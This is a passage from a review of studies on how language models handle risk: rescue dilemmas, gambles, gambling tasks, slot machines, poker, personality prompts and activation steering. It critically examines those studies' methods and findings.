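The search starts at N = 60. N doubles if the model favours the safer rescue and halves if it favours the riskier one, until the model switches. A binary search then narrows the range between the last two values to at most five people. A model that always favours the higher expected value ends at 58 or 62, depending on which rescue it favours at N = 60, or at 60 if its points average out evenly between the two rescues at that value. A model that still favoured the safer rescue at N = 3,840 would count as extremely risk-averse,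 and one that still favoured the riskier rescue at N = 1 would count as extremely risk-seeking.

No model came near either limit. The researchers ran the search with an earthquake, a wildfire and a chemical spill. The table gives each model's median switching point and how often the model favoured the rescue with the lower expected value.

| Model | Switching point, expected values not stated | Switching point, expected values stated | Lower-value choices, not stated | Lower-value choices, stated |
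|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74 | 66 | 29.1% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80 | 62 | 15.8% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 58 | 58 | 27.7% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58 | 58 | 12.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4, Grok-4.1 Fast | 58–62 | 58–62 | 0–0.4% | 0% |

(The percentages cover only the values of N that the search tried in both versions.)

For the four models in the last row, practically all 50 answers to a question favoured the same rescue, even though the researchers sampled the answers instead of using greedy decoding. These models switched completely from one rescue to the other in about the right place, so all-or-nothing answers aren't a bad sign in themselves.

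Claude Sonnet 4.6 was mildly but consistently cautious. During the search, it answered six questions that had N between 60 and its switching points and did not state expected values. On five of them, at least 40 of the 50 answers favoured the safer rescue. Most of those answers split the points four to three, the narrowest possible margin.

A switching point of 74 has two possible explanations. A 60% chance is 1.5 times a 40% chance, while 74 people is 1.85 times 40 people. Sonnet may therefore treat saving 74 people as only 1.5 times as good as saving 40, or it may treat a 60% chance as 1.85 times as good as a 40% chance. Cohen and colleagues used only one pair of probabilities, so they can't tell these explanations apart. Neither way of choosing is necessarily a mistake, since a commander may reasonably accept saving fewer people on average for a better chance of saving someone.

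Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite often gave conflicting answers to the same question, so its lower-value choices reflect inconsistency more than a taste for risk. Claude Haiku 4.5's switching point of 80 is also uncertain, because it ranged from 62 to 80 when the researchers resampled the model's answers.

The published description of the method doesn't mention swapping the order of the rescues, so a bias towards the first option could look like caution. The researchers also report that no model favoured the riskier rescue at one N and the safer one at a higher N, but the method's binary search can't detect such a reversal.

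### What changes when the prompt states the expected values

Stating both expected values in the prompt lowered Sonnet's switching point from 74 to 66 and reduced lower-value choices in all four models that had made more than one such choice. A model can calculate these values from the other numbers in the prompt, so if those models had reliably done so and chosen accordingly, the extra sentences would have made no difference.

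The models may still have been able to do the multiplication. They may have skipped it, or done it and given the result little weight until the prompt drew attention to it. A sentence about expected value may also suggest to the model that it should decide by expected value. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't show whether the prompt supplied a missing calculation or changed the emphasis. A further test could state another correct figure just as prominently, such as each rescue's chance of saving nobody. If that also shifted the answers, emphasis would be at least part of the explanation.

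Failing to calculate expected values can't explain all of Sonnet's caution. When N was 64, the prompt stated that one rescue would save an expected 25.6 lives and the other 24. Sonnet still consistently favoured the rescue with 24 in two of the searches, though the difference is small.

### Odds in the prompt or a list of past payoffs

People often choose differently when they learn odds from experience instead of reading them. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, tested for a similar difference in 20 language models, six of which were versions saved partway through training. They gave the same gambles to 360 people.

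The study used three pairs of gambles:

- a 33% chance of 100 or a 34% chance of 96
- an 80% chance of 5,000 or a certain 3,500
- a 10% chance of 7 or a 20% chance of 4

Each pair also had a version with losses instead of gains. Some prompts stated the odds, and others listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each gamble. The researchers changed the order of the options, asked for different kinds of explanation, and sampled each answer ten times. They compared the choices with those of an imaginary player who always picks the option with the higher expected value.

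The models fell into two groups. Choices by the leading reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) correlated with those of the imaginary player at 0.86 to 1, compared with less than 0.5 for the leading chat models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The chat models also reacted strongly to the order of the options and to whether the prompt described gains or losses. For people, the correlation was only 0.14, but the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value.

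Pairs of related open models showed the same split. The maths-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B, for example, followed expected value much more closely than the ordinary chat version. Ge and colleagues conclude that training in mathematical reasoning is the main difference between the two groups.

That is plausible, but a reasoning model also works through a problem before it answers. The prompts asked for a letter and an explanation, so a chat model that wrote the letter first chose before it calculated anything. This might be why asking for a mathematical explanation often helped chat models less than asking for one sentence.

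The researchers also fitted a formula that separates risk attitude from how reliably a player picks the option it values more. With stated odds, the seven leading models had fitted risk attitudes close to each other's and to people's. Reliability differed much more, and was several times higher in the reasoning models than in the chat models. This suggests that much of the variation between models comes from differences in reliability rather than in risk attitude. The evidence is tentative because the fit used only three pairs of gambles, and another version of the formula produced a very different estimate of people's risk attitude.

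All the leading models followed expected value less closely when they saw past payoffs instead of odds. The change was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 and large for the chat models. Most of the open reasoning models also changed a lot, so reasoning doesn't guarantee that a model can use past payoffs well. People, by contrast, followed expected value slightly more closely when they saw past payoffs.

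Luck complicates this comparison because the first two gambles in the list differ by only 0.36 in expected value, so the worse one can easily have the higher average over 20 payoffs. A model that sensibly chose the higher average would then look wrong when judged by the true odds. Luck probably isn't the whole explanation, since GPT-5.1 stayed close to the imaginary player in both versions.

These results help explain the balloon failures. The balloon prompt gave a record of past balloons instead of odds, and none of the 35 models in that experiment was a reasoning model. Chat models that struggle to learn from a list of payoffs would probably also struggle to learn from a list of balloons.

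The balloon record is also harder to use because it can be incomplete. A player who stops after five pumps learns only that the balloon survived five, whereas in Ge and colleagues' study both lists are complete whatever the model does. But a model that uses a record poorly should choose erratically, so this difficulty alone doesn't explain why a model would always pump or never pump.

### Learning from cards

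Some chat models can learn hidden payoffs from their own choices. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* gave the Iowa Gambling Task to GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The player draws 80 cards from four decks. Every card pays a reward, and some also carry a penalty. Two decks pay more per card, but their large penalties make them worse in the long run. The player has to discover this by drawing cards.

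All five models chose the better decks more often than a comparison group of 120 people. Four of them came close to two standard algorithms for learning which option pays best. The researchers reworded the task and changed the payoffs so that the models couldn't repeat published answers, and rotated the order of the options to limit response bias.

The two good decks had the same long-run payoff, but one had frequent small penalties and the other had rarer, larger ones. People drew from the two decks about equally in the last ten rounds. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini preferred the deck with rarer penalties, while o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 preferred the deck with frequent ones.

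So hidden payoffs alone don't make models fail. But unlike the balloon game, the Iowa task lets a player who finds a good option keep choosing it until the end.

### Deciding how much to bet

The same researchers used the Cambridge Gambling Task to study bets with stated odds. The player sees ten boxes, some red and some blue, one of which hides a coin. The player guesses that box's colour and bets 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 95% of the current score. The player wins the amount bet if the guess is correct and loses it otherwise.

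All five models almost always chose the more common colour, even when the boxes were split six to four. People made more mistakes when the split was close. The models used the odds to choose a colour, but most hardly used them to choose a bet.

| Player | Typical bet | Total score compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 | About 90% at all odds | Higher |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above 60% | Higher |
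| GPT-4o | Mostly below 50% | About the same |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Mostly below 30%, higher at the best odds | Lower |
| People | About 25% at poor odds, rising as the odds improve | – |

Betting nearly the maximum every time suits a player who cares only about the average score, even though it looks reckless. If the chance of winning is p, betting a fraction f of the score changes the score by a fraction f(2p − 1) on average. With odds of six to four in the player's favour (p = 0.6), a 95% bet raises the score by an average of 19%.

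Such bets can go very badly even when the average outcome is good. A win multiplies the score by 1.95 and a loss multiplies it by 0.05, so one win and one loss leave less than a tenth of the original score. The Kelly rule, which gives the fastest typical growth over many rounds, is to bet a fraction 2p − 1 of the score, where p is the probability of winning. That is 20% at six to four and 80% at nine to one.

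GPT-4o bet moderate amounts that varied fairly little with the odds. A player seeking the highest average score would bet more, and a cautious player would bet much less at six to four than at nine to one. Gemini increased its bets at the best odds, as people did, but scored worst because it bet so little overall.

GPT-4o's pattern of choices stayed broadly the same when the researchers repeated the task in 19 variations, including lower temperatures and different roles.

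### A slot machine that loses money

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, gave each model $100 to play a slot machine that paid three times the bet 30% of the time. The model could bet or stop before every spin. Players lost an average of 10 cents per dollar bet, so anyone who cared only about expected value would have stopped immediately.

In one version each bet was fixed at $10, and in the other the model chose its own bet, from $5 up to its whole balance. The researchers wrote 32 prompts, one for each combination of five optional additions: an instruction to set its own target, an instruction to maximise its reward, a suggestion that there might be a hidden pattern, the payout, and the chance of winning. Each model played 3,200 games, 50 per prompt in each version. The original study covered four proprietary models, and a later version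 of the paper added two open ones.

| Model | Bankrupt, fixed $10 bets | Bankrupt, own bets | Average rounds, fixed bets | Average rounds, own bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21.3% | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6.3% | 2.6 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | 5.2 | 27.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | 9.0 | 28.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 5.4% | 3.8 | 7.7 |

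Part of this gap follows directly from bet size. A player who makes $10 bets must lose at least ten times to go bankrupt, while a player who bets everything on the first spin has a 70% chance of going bankrupt immediately. About two fifths of Gemini's bankruptcies came from a single large first bet.

Lee and colleagues therefore also compared fixed bets of $10, $30, $50 and $70 with freely chosen bets up to the same amounts. In a test of three models with the fullest prompt, free choice led to more bankruptcies at all four limits. In some cases this was because models refused to place large fixed bets. GPT-4o-mini, for example, bet in only 36% of games when the fixed bet was $70. But Gemini played every game at $70 in both versions, and its bankruptcy rate was 20% with fixed bets and 62% with free choice. Its average bet was smaller when it could choose, but it played about twice as many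 rounds.

The researchers then added the freedoms one at a time for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Rule | Bankrupt | Average bet | Bet again after the first loss | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every bet is $70 | 2% | $68 | 18% | 1.0 |
| The model chooses one bet, up to $70, for the whole game | 5% | $37 | 45% | 1.9 |
| The model chooses a new bet each round, up to $70 | 85% | $31 | 100% | 15.9 |
| The model chooses a new bet each round, up to $100 | 80% | $31 | 100% | 15.1 |

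Llama went bankrupt most often under the rules that led to the smallest bets. After losing a fixed $70 bet, it had $30 left and would have had to bet all of it to continue, so it usually stopped. When it could make a smaller bet, it always continued. Its bankruptcies came mainly from not stopping, as did the burst balloons of the models that pumped every balloon until it burst.

### When the prompt states the odds of a losing game

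Lee and colleagues' optional additions to the prompt make it possible to test directly whether hidden odds were the problem. A prompt with both the payout and the chance of winning contains everything needed to work out that playing the machine loses money on average. All four models in this analysis went bankrupt more often when they had this information, which at first sight suggests that it made their choices worse.

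The comparison was misleading because those prompts contained more additions overall. Among prompts with the same number of additions, the bankruptcy rate was 5 to 8 percentage points lower when both figures were included. So stating the odds seems to have helped only a little. With both figures and one other addition, the models still went bankrupt in 28% of games.

In another experiment, the researchers told models outright that the game had a negative expected value and that stopping immediately was best by that measure. The models could bet up to $70.

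| Model | Bankrupt without the instruction | Bankrupt with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32% | 2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 15% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 47% |

The instruction almost eliminated bankruptcies for Gemini and Gemma. Stating expected values had a similar effect in the rescue study, but here the prompt also named the best action. Llama still went bankrupt in nearly half its games, so failure to calculate the odds can't be the only cause.

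The later version of the paper also includes an investment game that states the odds of every option. The model can leave the game safely or choose among three risky investments. When not told to set a target, Gemini chose the riskiest investment in 88% of its decisions and Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2%. Models can therefore differ widely even when the odds are stated. But the options appeared in a fixed order for each model, so response bias may account for part of the gap.

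The instruction to set a target raised Claude's bankruptcy rate in this game from 21% to 42%, and GPT-4o-mini's from 16% to 50%. Some of this increase may be obedience more than a taste for gambling, because a player who has to reach a target above the current balance can't do so by leaving the game.

### Whether this is addiction

Lee and colleagues compare the models' behaviour with symptoms of gambling disorder, such as betting more to recover losses. The evidence for this close comparison is weak. Across the original four models, bets increased more often after wins than after losses, and the models were also more likely to continue after a win. In the later version, one sign of loss chasing is a rise in the share of its balance that a model bets, but that share rises automatically when a model loses and then repeats the same bet.

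The researchers also report a strong correlation between bankruptcy and an "irrationality index". But 40% of the index is the average share of the balance that the model bets, and another 30% is how often it bets at least half. Players who bet larger shares of their money go bankrupt more often in a losing game, so the correlation is little evidence of addiction. The experiments do show that some models keep playing a losing game when they can choose their bets.

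A literature search found no independent replication or published critique of the slot-machine study by late 2026. The closest related experiment is in *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (Dubedy, 2026), which gave GPT-4.1 slot machines with hidden odds and a limit of 50 rounds. In some sessions the model played a rich person with $10,000 who was told to "avoid unnecessary risk", and in others a poor person with $50 who was told to "take calculated risks".

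The same model lasted an average of 1.1 rounds as the rich character, including the round in which it stopped, and 37.4 as the poor character. The counts in the paper imply that it made only 16 bets in 150 sessions as the rich character, and chose to stop only about five times in 150 sessions as the poor one. Dubedy sampled the answers at temperature 1, so greedy decoding can't explain either extreme.

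Dubedy relates the difference to prospect theory, a theory of human choice in which people take more risks when they see themselves as losing. A simpler explanation is that one character was instructed to avoid risk and the other to take it. GPT-4.1 also seems to have learned little about the hidden odds. On a scale from 0 to 100, its average fairness rating was 60 for a machine that won half the time and 54 for one that won 35% of the time.

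## Whether a model's risk-taking agrees across tasks and with what it says about itself

If a model has a lasting risk attitude, it should be similarly bold or cautious across tasks, and its description of itself should match its choices. People don't meet this standard very well.

### How well risk measures agree in people

Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin 39 measures of risk-taking. These came from behavioural tasks, including the balloon task and the Columbia Card Task, questionnaires about willingness to take risks, and questions about how often people smoked, gambled or did other risky things. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, later pooled long-running surveys with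 358 measures and 579,114 respondents.

| Measures compared | Average correlation, Frey and colleagues | Average correlation, Bagaïni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tasks with each other | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Willingness questionnaires with each other | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Reports of risky habits with each other | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Behavioural tasks with willingness questionnaires | 0.06 | About 0.1 or less |
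| Behavioural tasks with reports of risky habits | 0.03 | About 0.1 or less |

A correlation of 0.08 means that people's results on one task account for less than 1% of the variation in their results on another. When Frey and colleagues ranked everyone on each task and averaged each person's ranks, the averages were almost what random ranking would produce.

Part of the reason is noise. When 109 of the participants repeated the measures six months later, the correlation between their first and second results averaged 0.46 for the tasks and 0.68 for the willingness questionnaires. Inconsistent results on a task limit how strongly it can correlate with other measures. But the gap between tasks and questionnaires remained after Frey and colleagues corrected for noise, and Bagaïni and colleagues found that reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed.

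The tasks also seem to draw on different abilities. Olschewski, Rieskamp and Hertwig (2023), in *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement*, found that people with better working memory and numeracy reported slightly higher risk tolerance. In behavioural tasks the link averaged zero and varied widely, which the researchers attribute to how each task lays out its choices. Mistakes can produce this variation, because someone who answers at random takes the risky option half the time. That person looks bold in a task where most people play safe and timid in one where most people take the risk.

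Two risk tasks can predict the same behaviour in opposite directions. In *The role of future planning, patience, and risk tolerance for prospective reciprocity*, Keupp, Grüneisen and colleagues (2026) gave 297 people the balloon task, gambles with stated odds and gambles learned from experience. The same people played a game in which helping a partner could bring help in return later. Those who pumped the balloon more did more of this strategic helping, while those who took more risks in the learned gambles did less. Choices in the gambles with stated odds did not predict helping. The effects were small, and the study's seven predictors together explained only 10% of the differences in helping.

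People do seem to have a lasting attitude to risk. Frey and colleagues extracted a general risk score, based mainly on questionnaires and reports of risky habits, and people's scores six months apart correlated at 0.85. The score explained little or nothing of what people did in the tasks. So a model that takes risks in one task and avoids them in another may still have a risk attitude that the tasks measure badly.

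### Drones, patients and investments

Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, report much better agreement between tasks for models than psychologists usually find for people. They gave three tasks to six models and 100 people:

- steering a drone across a grid with walls and a hidden wind
- deciding how urgently a simulated patient needs treatment, on a five-level scale used in emergency departments
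- dividing money among three assets with low, medium and high volatility, after seeing their recent prices

A reckless-looking decision can come from not noticing a danger or from noticing it and accepting it. To separate the two, the researchers had each player rate the risk from 0 to 100. They sorted the decisions into five categories, from most cautious (1) to boldest (5), and fitted a curve relating decisions to ratings. If x is the rating divided by 100 and E(x) is the average decision category at that rating, then

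risk attitude = ∫₀¹ E(x) dx

This is the average height of the curve. A player scores 3 if their decisions fall steadily from category 4 at no perceived risk to category 2 at the highest perceived risk. The researchers measure the steepness of the curve separately and call it risk sensitivity.

They also checked whether each model behaved consistently when given the same situation 30 times. In the table, the variation in ratings is the standard deviation as a percentage of the average rating. The next column gives the share of trials, among those with similar ratings, in which the model made its most common decision. Both columns are averages over the three tasks, and rank 1 is the most cautious.

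| Model | Variation in ratings | Most common decision | Drone rank | Patient rank | Investment rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.2% | 99.7% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.0% | 95.3% | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7.0% | 88.0% | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen3 Max | 20.2% | 96.3% | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 87.7% | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Grok 4 | 16.1% | 80.3% | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Most of the models were very consistent on average, with a few exceptions in individual tasks. For example, Qwen3 Max's ratings in the drone task varied by 52%, and Grok 4 made its most common decision about patients in only 66% of trials.

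High consistency alone would not show that a model has a risk attitude, because a model that never pumps a balloon would also make its most common decision 100% of the time. The fitted curves are better evidence, because they sloped downwards for every model in every task, which means the models chose more cautiously when they rated the risk higher. The models kept the same order across tasks when ranked by the height of their curves, but not when ranked by steepness.

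Five of the six models ranked in the same order of risk-taking in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, took the most risk in the drone-piloting task and the least in the other two. Sun and colleagues report perfect agreement between the rankings (Kendall's W = 1, p = 0.017), but only after leaving Grok 4 out. With all six models, W falls to 0.62, and the same approximate test gives a p of about 0.10.

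Five of the six models rank in the same order in all three tasks, and this is probably not luck. If the rankings were random, the chance of five particular models matching in this way would be 1 in 14,400. Leaving out the model that doesn't fit makes a chance match more likely, because any of the six could have been left out, but the probability is still only about 1 in 2,400. Even so, with one exception in six, nobody could safely predict a new model's behaviour in one task from its behaviour in another.

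The drone task may be the exception, rather than Grok 4, since the patient and investment tasks ranked all six models identically. The drone score compares how often the pilot moved up or down with how often it moved forward while the wind was blowing, and counts upward and downward moves as corrections for the wind. But in the published prompt, the wind pushes the drone left or right, along its route. Moving up or down can't correct for that, and may only show that the pilot was going round a wall. The pilot also rated the danger only after the flight, when it had already seen its collisions.

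### When the risk rating is itself a habit

More seriously, the method assumes in all three tasks that a rating of 70 means the same thing from every model, but the rating is only what the model writes when asked.

Suppose two models make identical decisions about every patient, but one habitually gives risk ratings 20 points higher. Any given rating from that model corresponds to a milder case, so its decision at that rating is bolder and its curve is higher. Its measured risk attitude would be bolder even though its decisions were the same. If it gave high ratings in all three tasks, it would also look consistently bold across domains. The stable order could therefore come partly from how the models use a 0–100 scale.

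Comparing decisions in identical situations, without using the ratings, would show how much this matters. Other researchers could do this without new experiments, because Sun and colleagues have published the data from the repeated trials. If GPT-5.2 also takes more risk than Claude by that measure, the case for a real difference becomes much stronger. However, without the ratings, which were meant to separate the two explanations, it would be harder to tell whether GPT-5.2 accepts more danger or estimates the danger to be lower.

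The researchers also found that attitudes varied less between models than between people, and attribute this to training that averages over many people's feedback. Six models are too few to say much about variation. The human estimates may also vary more because they are noisier, since people had at most 15 minutes while each model completed 100 trials per task. The study included no base models, which would be the natural comparison for testing whether feedback training reduces variation.

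### Poker at rising stakes

*Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* avoids the problem with ratings because it counts only what models do, in this case when playing no-limit Texas Hold'em poker. Each player gets two private cards and bets before any shared cards appear. The study measures participation, the share of hands in which a model chooses to put chips in at that stage, and proactiveness, the share in which it raises the bet.

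Six models each played 30 sessions of 100 poker hands against copies of themselves. GPT-5.4 was the boldest, entering about 45% of hands and raising in about 21%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro entered only 18–23%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro were in between. The differences between models were larger than the variation between one model's sessions.

The profiles mostly stayed the same when the six models played each other. Four showed no significant change, while GPT-5.4 became bolder and Gemini more cautious. GPT-5.4 won 31% of all hands at these mixed tables and Gemini won 8%. The published figures give the chips won in winning hands but leave out the chips lost in the others, so they don't show whether bolder play gained more chips overall.

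The researchers then raised the stakes by increasing the big blind, the larger of the two forced bets, from 10 chips to 50, 100 and 200. Every player had 1,000 chips. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, for each increase.

| Model | Change in hands entered | Change in hands raised |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | −2.2 | −0.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −3.9 | −2.5 |
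| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −4.8 | −3.1 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | −4.7 | −2.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.3 | −3.7 |

Over the three steps, GPT-5.4 still entered most of the hands it would have entered before, but it raised only about half as often. Claude did both less often. Gemini hardly changed, perhaps because it was already cautious.

Higher blinds put a larger share of a player's chips at risk but don't change the basic odds of entering a hand. At the lowest level a player puts in 10 chips for a chance at the 15 already in the pot, and at the highest 200 for a chance at 300. So most of the models were responding to the stakes and not just the odds, as a cautious person would. They may also have been applying poker advice, since good strategy depends on how many chips a player has relative to the blinds, and the prompt included an instruction to take this into account.

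In another test, one player started with only 500 or 100 chips while the others started with 1,000. No model gambled more when it had fewer chips than the others. Most became more cautious, MiMo most of all. GPT-5.4 kept entering hands but raised less when it had only 100 chips, and Gemini again barely changed.

The poker ranking only partly matches the one from the drone, patient and investment tasks. OpenAI's model was the boldest in both studies, except in the drone task, where Grok 4 was bolder. Anthropic's model was the most cautious of the five consistent models in Sun and colleagues' study, but at poker it entered more hands than three of the other five models. The two studies used different versions of the models, so the mismatch could come from a change between versions or from the kind of disagreement between tasks that is normal in people.

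### Personality prompts and gambles

The other way to look for a lasting attitude is to use the model's self-descriptions. In *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour*, Hartley and colleagues (2025) studied how personality is related to gambling in GPT-4o. They described a gamble and asked for the smallest sum of money the model would accept instead. For a 90% chance of $100, a risk-neutral player would say $90, a cautious one less and a risk-seeking one more.

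GPT-4o's answers were almost always the expected value. The prompt asked it to think step by step and give a reason before answering, so it could have calculated the average payoff. If it did, its answers show correct arithmetic and are little evidence of any attitude to risk.

The researchers then told GPT-4o to respond as someone with a particular personality. They varied one of the Big Five traits at a time (openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), using lists of adjectives such as "very messy, very irresponsible". To measure the effect on choices about gains, they fitted a formula in which a sum x has the subjective value x^α. An α of 1 means risk neutrality, and a lower α means more caution. At α = 0.8, a 50% chance of $100 is worth about $42 if the odds are not distorted.

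Openness had the strongest effect, with a correlation of 0.63 between its level in the prompt and α. More open people also tend to take more risks. But no personality made GPT-4o risk-seeking for gains, so the prompts mainly changed how risk-averse it was.

The older GPT-4-Turbo was more cautious overall when the prompt described a higher level of openness. Risk-taking rose with openness among the levels described by "closed" adjectives and among those described by "open" ones, but it fell when the prompt switched from the "closed" set to the "open" set. The model may have been reacting to particular words, such as "socially conservative" in one of the "closed" descriptions, rather than to openness as a single trait.

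### Questionnaires that don't predict behaviour

A personality prompt gives a model its self-description. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' own questionnaire answers predict what they do. The researchers gave 12 chat models a Big Five questionnaire and a self-regulation questionnaire, then five behavioural tasks. One of these, the Columbia Card Task, measured risk-taking. The others measured social bias, two aspects of honesty, and giving in to a user's opinion.

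Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction expected from people, compared with 50% by chance. Across all links, the larger models matched the expected direction somewhat more often, at 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3-235B, but only Qwen3-235B was clearly above chance.

Personality prompts didn't make models' behaviour match what they said about themselves. Telling models to be agreeable strongly raised their agreeableness scores but barely changed how often they gave in to the user.

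These results are a good reason not to use a personality questionnaire to predict how a model will gamble. They are weaker evidence that models' self-descriptions are uninformative, because the expected directions come from studies of people, whose questionnaire answers are also barely correlated with their behaviour in risk tasks. Frey and colleagues' study found an average correlation of 0.06 in people, which would be very hard to detect in a few dozen runs of a model.

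Han and colleagues also looked for links within each model. They varied the instructions, temperature and random seed, and tested whether a model took more risks in settings where it also described itself as, for example, more extraverted. But they had already found that chat models describe themselves in much the same way each time, and an extraversion score that hardly changes can't predict changes in risk-taking. Comparing models that take more risks with models that take fewer is a different test, but response bias would complicate that too, because it accounts for so much of the difference between models on questionnaires.

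### Models trained to take risks

Training can produce much larger differences in risk-taking than random seeds do, and models' self-descriptions then follow their behaviour. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on multiple-choice economic decisions in which the answer was always the riskier option. The examples never described this behaviour, but the models came to describe themselves as risk-seeking, using words such as "bold". Models trained on the safer options described themselves as cautious.

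Ouyang and colleagues found a similar pattern in their safety-training experiment, though they trained the model on ethical questions rather than gambles. The version that nearly always called itself risk-averse also staked far less than the original model.

So a model's self-description can carry information about its choices even when nobody has told it how it behaves. It is less clear whether the model has learned something about itself, because training on risky options may make any bold answer more likely, including the word "bold". Steering experiments can test more directly whether choices and self-descriptions depend on the same internal information.

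Betley and colleagues' results are compatible with Han and colleagues'. Betley and colleagues asked about risk itself after a large change in behaviour, whereas Han and colleagues used broad personality traits and the small variations of an unchanged model. A real link would be much harder to see under those conditions.

### How stable attitudes could produce all-or-nothing pumping

The models with stable profiles are two to three years newer than the ones that failed the balloon game, which may fully explain the difference. But a single model could also have a stable attitude to risk and still pump the balloon in an all-or-nothing way.

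A poker player who follows a fixed rule of entering only with the best 20% of hands looks moderate over many deals, with a participation rate of about 20%. If the player is dealt the same two cards every time, the same rule produces a rate of either 0% or 100%. The balloon prompt may hardly change between pumps, so a model following a fixed rule could look all-or-nothing there too.

Sun and colleagues distinguish between perceived risk and decision. A model could respond sensibly to the risk it perceives and still never stop pumping if it didn't perceive the risk rising as the balloon grew. The rise is easy to miss because, on the largest balloon, the chance of bursting is 0.8% at the first pump and still only 1.6% after 64. The amount at stake grows much faster, from nothing to 64 points.

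Before each pump, an experimenter could therefore ask the model how likely the balloon is to burst and how many points it would lose. Half of the runs should leave these questions out, because answering them might change the decision. If the model gets the points wrong or puts the chance of a burst at zero, its all-or-nothing play reveals little about its risk attitude. If it gives sensible figures for both and still pumps until every balloon bursts, the failure lies in how it turns those estimates into a decision.

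## Looking inside models: whether risk and delay are represented and used

A model that never stops pumping may tell an experimenter that the balloon is unlikely to burst, but its pumping may not depend on any such estimate. Researchers with access to the model's activations can look for the estimate directly and test whether changing it changes the model's choice. Outside researchers can do this only with open models, because companies don't release the activations of models like Claude and GPT-5.4. Most of the evidence therefore comes from models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

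### Reading, swapping and changing activations

For each token in a prompt, a language model keeps a list of numbers, usually several thousand, called activations. Each layer of the model in turn reads these lists and adds to them. After the last layer, the list for the final token determines the probability of each possible next token.

To build the simplest probe for risk, researchers take the average activations at one layer for high-risk prompts and subtract the average for low-risk ones:

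d = average activations (high risk) − average activations (low risk)

The result is called a direction, d, and it gives how much each number in the activations tends to rise or fall when the risk is high. The researchers then measure how far the activations for new prompts lie along d. If this measurement separates high-risk prompts from low-risk ones, the level of risk can be read from the activations at that layer.

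Activation patching copies activations from a model's run on one prompt into its run on another. Suppose two prompts are identical except that the balloon bursts by pump 128 in the first and by pump 8 in the second. Researchers run the model on the second prompt and save its activations. They then run it on the first prompt, replacing the activations at one layer with the saved ones. If the model's planned number of pumps falls from about 64 towards 4, the saved activations carry information that the model uses. Repeating this at each layer shows where the information matters.

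In steering, if h is the original list of numbers and d̂ is the direction scaled to a length of one, the new list is

h′ = h + ασd̂

Here σ is the standard deviation of the activations along the direction, and α is the dose. A dose of 1 moves the activations by one standard deviation, and a negative dose moves them in the opposite direction.

Researchers can also remove the direction:

h′ = h − (h·d̂)d̂

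This sets the activations' position along d̂ to zero and leaves everything else alone.

### Why a readable quantity may have no effect

Suppose a model computes two numbers from each prompt. The first is 1 when the prompt describes a risky bet and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 when the prompt contains the word "maximise" and 0 otherwise. The later layers use only the second number to set the bet, which is large when that number is 1. A probe could read the risk perfectly from the first number, but changing that number would never change the bet. If risky prompts also tended to contain "maximise", the first number would predict the model's bets without influencing them.

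Something like this may happen in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model that Walsh and Barkett (2026) tested in *Representation Without Control*. People tend to take more risks after a loss that could still be reversed, such as a fall in the price of shares they still own, than after a settled loss. Walsh and Barkett built a direction from 756 pairs of prompts that differed in whether a gain or loss was settled. At layer 18, the direction separated the two kinds of prompt, including in new pairs written by a different model.

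Steering along this direction had no consistent effect on risk-taking. Gemma could bet 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs, and its average bet rose by 7 to 15 francs whether the researchers steered towards "settled" or "still open". The median change was zero. Within matched pairs, differences along the direction were also nearly uncorrelated with differences in bets (correlation 0.07).

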